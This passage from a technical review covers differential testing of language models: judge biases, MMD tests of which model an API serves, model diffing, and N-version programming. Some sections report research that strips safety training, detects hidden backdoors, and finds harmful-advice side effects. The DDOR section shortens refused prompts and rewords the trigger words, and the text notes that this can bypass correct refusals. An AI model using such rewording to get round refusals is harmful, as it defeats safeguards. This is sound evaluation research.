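where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9 per cent but a kappa of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement badly overstates what judges can do. Chance does not seem to explain the whole gap, however. With two equally common verdicts, pₑ is 0.5, and an agreement of 84.9 per cent gives a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa probably includes them. If so, many of the disputed cases may resemble Saturn and Jupiter, where neither answer is clearly better.

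A judge may also favour an answer because of its position. If the tester presents every pair in both orders, an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. In the MT-Bench tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 percentage points away from 50%, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2. Repetition alone does not reveal this bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same results each time.

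Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. Having one judge vote several times hardly helped, because it mostly repeated its errors. A single vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right in 46.3 per cent of cases, and a majority of five votes in 48.2 per cent. The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, but Yang and colleagues swayed judges by padding an answer with harmless text.

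Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as among different Gemini models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the best single judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that swapping the order of answers and adding more judges do not remove a bias that all the judges share. In that study, judges' ratings of a text's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

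*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that found judges can favour their own answers and those of related models. An old version used to judge a new one may therefore favour the old answers.

Judges do better on questions with definite answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93 per cent of answers in a factual recall test. Its mistakes partly cancelled out, so the scores it gave the tested models differed from the human-labelled scores by an average of 1.44 percentage points. That is accurate enough to rank models that are ten points apart, but not to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent.

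### Properties that a program can check

A program can check some properties of an answer without a judge. It can run code against tests, compare the final number in a mathematics solution with the known result, or confirm that other software can parse a reply. For these properties, differential testing works as it does for compilers. If two model versions each write a sorting function, a tester can run both functions on thousands of lists and investigate every difference.

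Such checks cover only part of most answers. Checking whether the reply to the telescope prompt names a planet catches the refusal but accepts the false claim about Mars. The checks are still useful because they can detect changes that a judge might overlook, such as the backquotes that GPT-4 began to put around its code in 2023.

### Comparing two distributions

A tester can learn little from a single answer when a model picks tokens at random, but the probabilities of the model's possible answers stay the same unless the model or its software changes. The tester can therefore collect many answers from each version and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

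One measure of the difference between two distributions is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

P and Q are the distributions of the old and new versions' answers to a prompt. The answers y and y′ are two independent draws from P, z and z′ are two from Q, and E is the average over these draws. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. The MMD is positive when answers from the same version resemble each other more than answers from different versions do.

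Suppose the old version recommends Saturn 70 per cent of the time and Jupiter 30 per cent, while the new version recommends each half of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers name the same planet and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the old version match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the new version with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

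Random samples rarely give exactly 0 even if the versions are identical, so the tester needs to know how large an MMD chance can produce. A permutation test finds out in three steps:

1. Calculate the MMD between the two sets of answers.
2. Mix the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this many times.
3. Count how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of splits, conclude that the distributions differ.

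### Is this API serving the right model?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used the MMD to check whether companies that sell access to an open model serve the model its developer released. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is a token, "Saturn has bright rings" and "Saturn has many moons" score 2. A kernel that required identical answers would be nearly useless for long texts, because a small sample may contain no two identical answers.

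They tried the test on five models with known changes, such as storing the weights in fewer bits or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Each test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and compared about ten answers per prompt from the original model with about ten from the changed one, each up to 50 tokens long. The median power, the probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4 per cent. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Using only the Wikipedia prompts, it could also detect extra training on computer code, which suggests that such training affects a model's output far beyond the subject of the training.

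In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the released weights. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

The MMD is only loosely related to quality. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two versions of a model explained about 39 per cent of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of the model with weights stored in fewer bits both solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems, but the MMD between them was large. Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code, while the compressed copy wrote nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks.

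A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found the test less sensitive, with power that stayed below 20 per cent when the weights of smaller models were stored in fewer bits. The MMD could also be large between services that ran the same model on different software. That is a false alarm for a tester who wants to know which weights a company uses, but the distributions of answers may really have differed.

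Newer methods detect much smaller changes at a lower cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x" and compare the average log probabilities of the reply's first token. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.915 at detecting small changes, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. But only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned these probabilities.

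Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one token stops appearing. DiffChaser searched for images near the boundary between two classes for a similar reason. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method could usually detect a single step of extra training. It found eight lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days. One company's public log confirmed that the company had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

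A dishonest company might send only some requests to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore tests services with prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and *SLICE* (2026) estimates the share of requests that a different model answered.

### Betting that behaviour has changed

Developers who have deliberately changed a model already know that the versions differ, so a test for any difference is of little use to them. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a test for whether one kind of behaviour has changed by more than a chosen tolerance ε. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and the test compares only the distributions of these scores.

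The procedure resembles a series of bets that the behaviour has changed. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the scores of the old and new versions' answers. The function φ is a small neural network, trained on the results so far to give higher values to the old version's scores than to the new one's. If the versions differ by no more than ε, the tester cannot expect to gain. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, so the tester can stop and report a change when it does.

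If φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.1 for every prompt and ε is 0, the wealth grows by 10 per cent with each prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With ε at 0.05, passing 20 takes 67 prompts. The tester can check the result after every prompt without raising the false alarm rate, whereas repeating an ordinary test until it gives a significant result would eventually produce a false alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in small stages. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80 per cent of runs. When the researchers compared each of the three models with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. In another experiment, they compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya 23, a multilingual model. They set ε to the difference a better prompt made to Llama 3's scores. The test reported a change in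 nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

### A significant difference may be harmless

The two-sample test flagged Aya 23 because its translations were better than Llama 3's, with an average quality score of 0.297 compared with 0.168. The test measures how far apart two distributions are but doesn't show which is better.

The size of the difference doesn't show how harmful a change is either. In the telescope example, a harmless shift from Saturn to Jupiter gave an MMD of 0.08. Suppose the new version instead keeps recommending Jupiter 30 per cent of the time, but makes the false claim about Mars in 2 per cent of its answers and recommends Saturn in the other 68 per cent. The MMD is then 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, a hundredth as large, although this is the change that the developers would want to fix.

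The result also does not identify the cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that regularly sends the same prompts to a service and compares the answers with earlier ones. When it detected a change in a model at Parasail, the company explained that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. New weights could have triggered the same alarm. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) separates detecting a shift, which requires only a measure and a threshold, from explaining it. Other methods are meant to describe the differences in words.

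Tests on ordinary prompts may miss a change that appears only in special circumstances. Richter and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

### How many answers a tester needs

A tester who can recognise failures may want to know whether they have become more common. To distinguish a failure rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each version is about

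n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers per version. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, it gives about 23,500. Model Equality Testing needed only about 250 answers per side because a change to the weights can affect every token, while a rare failure leaves most answers unaffected.

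The answers must be independent. If the tester sends each of 230 prompts ten times, and a version either always or never fails on a given prompt, the 2,300 answers give no more information than 230 would.

The calculation also assumes that the tester judges every answer correctly. Suppose a judge catches all real failures but also flags 5 per cent of good answers. The failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent then appear as 5.95 and 6.9 per cent, and the tester needs about 10,500 answers per version to tell them apart.

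### When an agent's first step differs

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and acting on the results. Suppose an old and a new version of an agent have to repair the same faulty program, and the old version reads the error log first while the new one starts with the source code. They then have different information, so their second steps are no longer outputs for the same input. One of them may also change its environment, for example by deleting a file it later needs.

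Leshin and colleagues warn that small early variations can grow into large ones in this kind of work. If two runs of the same version make the same choice at each step 95 per cent of the time, they will agree on all of 20 steps only 36 per cent of the time, so a tester who compared complete records would find a disagreement in most pairs.

When a program can check the agents' results, testers can compare those instead of the steps the agents took. Two repairs that pass the same thorough tests are equally acceptable, even if the agents read the files in a different order. But checking the final program will not reveal that an agent deleted somebody's data along the way, so testers have to check for harmful actions separately.

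Another approach is to put both versions in the same situation and compare only their next choice. *AgentProv* (2026) does this with fixed templates in which an agent must choose how to use its tools. It repeats each template many times, records how often the agent picks each option, and calculates the MMD between two services from these frequencies. The templates give both versions the same input, as a fixed text does for two servers, but they cover only certain situations, and a new version's actions may lead to others.

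A comparison of complete runs counts each run as one sample, however many steps it has, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Distinguishing a 1 per cent failure rate from a 2 per cent rate therefore takes about 2,300 runs of each version, and each run may last hours.

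## Turning differing answers into tested descriptions, 2022 to 2026

A tester who sends 1,000 open-ended prompts to two versions of a chatbot will usually get nearly 1,000 pairs of different answers. Model diffing looks for differences that recur across many prompts and describes each in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables". It serves the same purpose for these answers as deduplication does for failing compiler tests.

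Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues worked on a general form of this task in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, explain that such methods generate candidate descriptions of how two collections of text differ, then score each by how well it tells the collections apart. If "mentions a price" is true of 60 out of 100 texts in one collection and 10 out of 100 in the other, someone who uses it to guess where each text came from will be right 75 per cent of the time. If "is written in English" is true of every text, guesses based on it will be right only 50 per cent of the time.

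### From 1,000 pairs of answers to a list of differences

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' answers, so outsiders can use them on models whose weights are secret. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and got one answer to each from both models. The first method uses another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and has four steps:

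1. For each prompt, Gemini reads both answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" look alike. It converts each difference into numbers that represent its meaning and puts similar ones into clusters.
3. Gemini condenses each cluster into one testable statement, called a hypothesis.
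4. The program restores the names and attributes the hypothesis to the model that the cluster names more often. If that model accounts for less than 65 per cent of the cluster, the program discards it.

If 30 of 40 notes about wordiness name model A, the hypothesis becomes "Model A is wordier", but if only 24 do, the program drops it. This cutoff is a weak filter for small clusters. With ten notes and no real difference between the models, seven or more notes would name the same model about 34 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore tested the surviving hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

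### Reading answers through a sparse autoencoder

The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that makes a language model's internal calculations easier to interpret. While a model reads a token, it represents the token and its context by a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

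The function σ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights W and b to bring x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is called a feature, and after training many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder with 65,536 features to compare collections of text. A language model names each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not and suggesting what the first ten have in common. To compare two models, a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers of both, and the features whose activity differs most between the two sets become the candidate differences. In one comparison, this method showed that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine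 other models did.

Kempf and colleagues changed the method so that the reader sees the prompt as well as the answer. The same answer, "Yes, you should do it", is good advice after "Should I help my friend?" but terrible advice after "Should I hurt my friend?"

### How often a difference appears, and how reliably

To test a hypothesis h on n new prompts, Kempf and colleagues had a judge model read each pair of answers and decide which one fitted the description better, or that neither did. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis named, and the program shuffled the order of the answers. Let J(h, i) be 1 if the judge picks the predicted model on prompt i, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 if it picks neither. Two numbers then measure how well the hypothesis generalises:

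frequency = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number with J = 1) / (number with J ≠ 0).

Earlier work had used a single score, the share of prompts where the hypothesis was right minus the share where it was wrong. This equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), so very different hypotheses can get the same score. For example, a rare and possibly serious change that appears on 10 per cent of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. A slight tendency that appears on every prompt, but in the predicted model only 55 per cent of the time, also scores 0.1.

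Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness, meaning how much the difference would matter if it were real, and for abstraction. "Uses the character | more often" has the lowest level of abstraction. A high abstraction rating is not always better, since "gives better answers" is too vague to act on.

### Short answers, tables and a missed assumption

Two of the experiments used models that researchers had trained to behave differently, so the right answer was known. The third compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. The table shows some of the hypotheses, with results in per cent.

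| Model with the behaviour | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100.0 | 3.4 |
| Same | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2 | 82.6 |
| Same | Makes up facts | Language model | 71.3 | 39.1 |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 96.5 | 11.4 |
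| Same | Uses the characters that draw tables | Autoencoder | 95.7 | 9.2 |
| Same | Divides answers into clear sections | Language model | 70.0 | 87.4 |

The harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 test prompts, but always in the retrained model. Both methods detected it. Only the language-model method detected that the retrained Qwen's answers had become much shorter. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tokens, which had fallen from an average of 495.8 per answer to 68.1. They also confirmed by counting that tables had become more common in Gemini's answers, rising from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

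Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 across the three experiments, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder. For the two Gemini versions, average accuracy was only 63.4 per cent with the language model and 72.3 per cent with the autoencoder, probably because ordinary revisions of a model differ less from each other than a model does from a deliberately altered copy.

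Jiang and colleagues had judged autoencoders more favourably. In their tests, the autoencoder found larger differences than language-model methods did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. The results may disagree because Kempf and colleagues had improved the language-model method, and because Jiang and colleagues compared differences in frequency. The lower cost helps most when comparing many models, because the features of each answer need to be calculated only once.

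Neither method found the trained behaviour in the remaining experiment, where a Gemma model had learned to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption did appear when Kempf and colleagues asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal it. They collected 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both the original model and the retrained one. Fewer than 7 per cent of the answers assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly, so the methods had nothing to find. A tester who didn't know about the training would have had no reason to ask about weddings.

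### One cause, several descriptions

If several failing programs pass after developers fix a compiler bug, their failures probably had the same cause. Language models have no equivalent fix. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training a model to stop one can change others. Two differences that disappear after retraining may therefore have had separate causes.

Model diffing therefore groups differences by what their descriptions mean, which can put effects of the same cause in different groups. The retrained Qwen's harmful advice, short answers and invented facts ended up in three groups, although all three came from the same round of training. Grouping by meaning can also put effects of different causes in the same group. A new version might shorten its medical answers because of a safety rule and its programming answers because of new training examples, and "gives shorter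 answers" would cover both.

### Testing 200 descriptions at once

Pope and colleagues looked for the side effects of deliberate changes to a model. They used three sets of prompts: statements that express personality traits and opinions (Persona), openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete (BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They divided the sets by trait or topic into 135, 50 and 15 groups, and tested each group as follows:

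1. Split the prompts into two parts, keeping all answers to the same prompt together.
2. Show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model, taken from the first part, and have it write one hypothesis about how the models differ.
3. Give a second language model, the discriminator, the hypothesis and one prompt and answer from the second part, without saying which model wrote the answer. The discriminator rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
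4. Repeat this for 120 to 400 answers, half from each model, and check whether the original model's answers get higher scores.

The last step uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every score in one set with every score in the other. Suppose three answers from the original model score 80, 60 and 55, and three from the changed model score 70, 40 and 30. The original model's answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, or 78 per cent. A useless hypothesis would give about 50 per cent. With only three answers on each side, though, a useless hypothesis would produce a result at least this high 20 per cent of the time, a probability called the p-value. With 60 answers on each side, the same 78 per cent would have a p-value below one in a million.

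Researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05, but this rule fails when they test many hypotheses. If two models did not differ at all, each useless hypothesis would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing. Of 200 such hypotheses, about ten would pass, and the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent,

assuming independent tests. The tester would then have ten plausible sentences, each with a "significant" result, about differences that do not exist.

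Pope and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank. It accepts the hypothesis with that p-value and all those earlier in the order. This example has ten hypotheses, and the four not shown have p-values above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Below 0.05? | Accepted after correction? |
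|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | Yes | No |

The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false, to at most 5 per cent. If it accepts 100 hypotheses, about five may be false, and the tester can't tell which.

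### Side effects of ten edited facts

To test whether the method could find known differences, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to answer as a particular persona, such as a Hindu. They tried 36 personas four times each. In each trial, the method identified the persona from at least one group of prompts about other topics, and on average it did so from 65 per cent of those groups. The rate was only 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended to avoid adopting that persona.

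The researchers then examined three real changes. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the corrected test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |

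The first change made the model reason step by step, as expected. It also made the model more likely to reject harm, value honesty and support human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that it acquired these attitudes from DeepSeek-R1 along with the reasoning.

The second change, in which the researchers edited ten facts directly in the weights, had more surprising effects. One edit placed a person's death in Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also seemed more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change. If editing ten facts can change so much else, a "repair" to a model is poor evidence that the differences it removes had one cause.

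After the Harry Potter change, the model more often left BOLD's sentences incomplete or finished them with vague or false statements. The effect was mild, as even the best hypothesis ranked a random pair of answers correctly only 64 per cent of the time. None of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed. Without the correction, about seven would have passed by chance if the models had behaved identically on those prompts.

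A hypothesis that passes helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. Many of the hypotheses combine several claims about tone and content, and one correct claim may be enough to pass. A language model then condensed the accepted hypotheses into broader themes, including the greater willingness to justify harm, but Pope and colleagues did not test these themes statistically. The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the discriminator. For the ten edited facts, an average of 29.3 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with one discriminator, and 14.0 and 16.7 with two others. All three discriminators ranked the three changes by size in the same order.

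### Comparing predictions instead of answers

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared how well two language models predict human-written text. Their tool trains a sparse autoencoder on each word's meaning in context and the probability that each model gave the word. It then finds groups of words that one model predicts better, such as "were" in "if you were". This can reveal finer differences than reading the models' answers, but a model that predicts a word better does not necessarily write it more often. Tjuatja and Neubig tested eight such cases on newly generated texts, and six had p-values below 0.05. They mention no correction for multiple tests, but all six would have passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

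In *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025), a language model describes how the decisions of two small classifiers that work on tables of data differ. The description is scored by whether another language model can use it, along with one classifier's outputs, to predict the other's. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of cases, the predictions were up to 80 per cent accurate, but copying the first classifier's outputs would be right in 75 to 80 per cent of cases. Accuracy on the cases where the classifiers disagree is a better measure, because copying is always wrong there.

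### Shortening a refused prompt

When a difference appears on a long prompt, the tester may want to know which part causes it. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied delta debugging to harmless prompts that models refuse to answer. Their tool deletes sentences and then single words, sends what remains to the model at temperature zero, and keeps each deletion if the model still refuses. The tool reduces "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". When a language model changed that word to "terminate" in the full question, the tested model answered.

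The search took an average of about 11 model calls per prompt for XSTest, a set of short questions, and 18 for the longer prompts in OR-Bench. Rewording only the fragment identified by the search ended the refusal in 86 per cent of XSTest cases and 52 per cent of OR-Bench cases, averaged over six models. Rewriting the whole prompt worked in 83 and 64 per cent of cases, respectively. Rewording the fragment probably worked less often on OR-Bench because longer prompts often contain more than one trigger, while the search returns only one.

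Deleting words can also change what a prompt asks for. Another example in *DDOR* is "How can I create a misleading email for a security awareness training exercise?", which shrinks to "create misleading". The fragment omits the harmless purpose, so a model may have good reason to refuse it even if it was wrong to refuse the question. Zhou and colleagues warn in *DDOR* that a model may refuse the fragment and the full prompt for different reasons, a problem that resembles bug slippage in compiler testing.

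Existing tools can reliably detect undefined behaviour in a C program, but not a change of purpose. The tester could require a person or a judge model to confirm after each deletion that the purpose is unchanged, but the result would be longer and would depend on the judge.

Rewording also causes a problem if the original request was harmful, because a "repair" that gets the model to answer has bypassed a correct refusal. Three experts checked 300 prompts and found that OR-Bench's filter had passed as safe 28 per cent of those they considered harmful.

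### When "still fails" becomes a rate

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used delta debugging to shorten few-shot examples, the worked examples in a prompt that show a model what to do. Their examples were 1,749 characters long and showed how to break a programming request into numbered requirements and a logical formula. The tool kept a deletion only if the model still gave the expected results on two test tasks and gave them again in a repeat run. It treated unstable results as unresolved.

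Across six models and two temperatures, the tool removed an average of 65.3 per cent of the prompts' characters, with a range of 38.4 to 87.3 per cent. It kept the requirements themselves and labels such as "C1" more often than explanations of how one request related to the next. But when Alfageeh and colleagues ran the shortened prompts ten times, only four of the six models matched the original results every time at temperature zero, and three did at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, one model produced a required formula in only one of the ten runs.

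Two successful runs are weak evidence because a prompt that works half the time will pass both 25 per cent of the time. A reducer tries many variants, so some unreliable ones will pass by chance. This is the multiple-testing problem again, and repeating the final prompt, as Alfageeh and colleagues did, is a good way to expose it.

The same difficulty arises when a tester shortens a prompt that only sometimes causes a failure. Suppose a new version gives a harmful answer to the full prompt 30 per cent of the time. If the reducer tries each variant once, it will reject a shorter prompt that fails just as often 70 per cent of the time. If it tries each variant ten times and accepts any that fails at least once, it will accept 97 per cent of the variants that fail as often as the original. But it will also accept 40 per cent of variants whose failure rate has dropped to 5 per cent, so the reduction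 can drift towards prompts that rarely fail.

The reducer therefore has to estimate each variant's failure rate instead of checking whether it still fails. By the sample-size formula for failure rates, distinguishing 30 from 5 per cent takes about 32 answers to each prompt, so a search with 18 steps needs nearly 600 answers. Distinguishing 7 from 5 per cent takes about 2,200 answers to each prompt, which would make most searches impractical. If the tester wants to explain a difference between two versions, the reducer must also sample the old version, because a shorter prompt that makes both versions fail equally often no longer shows the difference.

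Shortened prompts do not always work on other models either. At temperature zero, 22 of 30 transfers in the few-shot experiment produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1 per cent. The examples that one Qwen model shortened worked on none of the other five models.

### What people still have to decide

A short program can check some hypotheses by counting tables or tokens, as Kempf and colleagues did. Others, such as "gives harmful advice", need a judge to read the answers, and the judge can be unreliable on subtle cases. In the Gemma experiment, the judge labeled only one of two travel articles as assuming a female reader, although both gave advice "especially for women" in almost the same words.

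People also have to decide which differences matter. For instance, the developers may have wanted the extra tables in the Gemini preview. Sorting by frequency would put the retrained Qwen's shorter answers far above its harmful advice. The interestingness ratings do better, but they depend heavily on wording. "Provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" scored 2.67 out of 5, below the 3.33 for making up facts. The autoencoder method described much the same behaviour as potentially harmful advice in the form of an overconfident, simplified solution, which scored 4.33. A developer who read only the hypotheses rated above 3 would have seen the harmful advice in the autoencoder method's list but not in the other.

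## Errors that all compared systems share, 1986 to 2026

Model diffing starts from differences between answers, so like all differential testing, it cannot find a mistake that both models make in the same way. How much this limit matters depends on how often separately built systems give the same wrong output, and that rate has varied greatly between experiments.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

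In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. Many calculations of the method's benefits assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and a journal article in January 1986 brought the experiment to a wide audience.

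Students in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program took a set of radar points, decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, and output 241 true-or-false values. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any value differed from a reference program's.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of inputs and failures are independent, the probability that at least two programs fail on the same input is

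P = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − pⱼ).

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one does. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on 127 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. The count would typically vary by about √127, or 11, by chance, so the result was about 100 standard deviations too high. A gap of 2.6 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

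Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students blamed the result on the experiment, which they said had imposed no strict development method and had tested the programs too little. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part. That study used a development method close to the critics' own and again rejected the hypothesis of independence. The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson.

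Another objection, from Mark Joseph, matters more for differential testing. He complained that Knight and Leveson treated a voting system as having failed whenever most of its programs failed together, even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a control system with no usable answer has failed too. A tester, however, can investigate the disagreement between two different wrong outputs, and misses the errors only when the outputs are identical.

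### Why compilers seemed to be different

The Csmith group knew about the 1986 result but never saw two unrelated C compilers give the same wrong output. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because most compiler bugs are in steps that work on an intermediate representation, the compiler's internal form of the program. These forms vary greatly between compilers, so a mistake in handling one is unlikely to recur in another.

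Other differences between the experiments probably contributed. Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which several programs failed, whether or not their outputs matched, while the Csmith group looked for identical wrong outputs. A checksum can take so many values that two unrelated mistakes will almost never produce the same one.

The kind of difficulty also differed, since many of the students' mistakes concerned the problem they were all given, while Csmith mainly tests optimisation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Csmith is poor at finding places where a compiler departs from the C standard, so it rarely tests the rules that several teams might misread in the same way. The frankencert tests did test such rules, and most TLS libraries wrongly rejected a kind of certificate that GnuTLS correctly accepted.

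Knight and Leveson had a reference program, but the Csmith group had only the compilers, so it would have missed any error that all of them shared. The group's experience suggests that such errors are unlikely for Csmith's programs but cannot rule them out.

### Coding agents repeat a geometry mistake

Ron and colleagues gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, which produced 48 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

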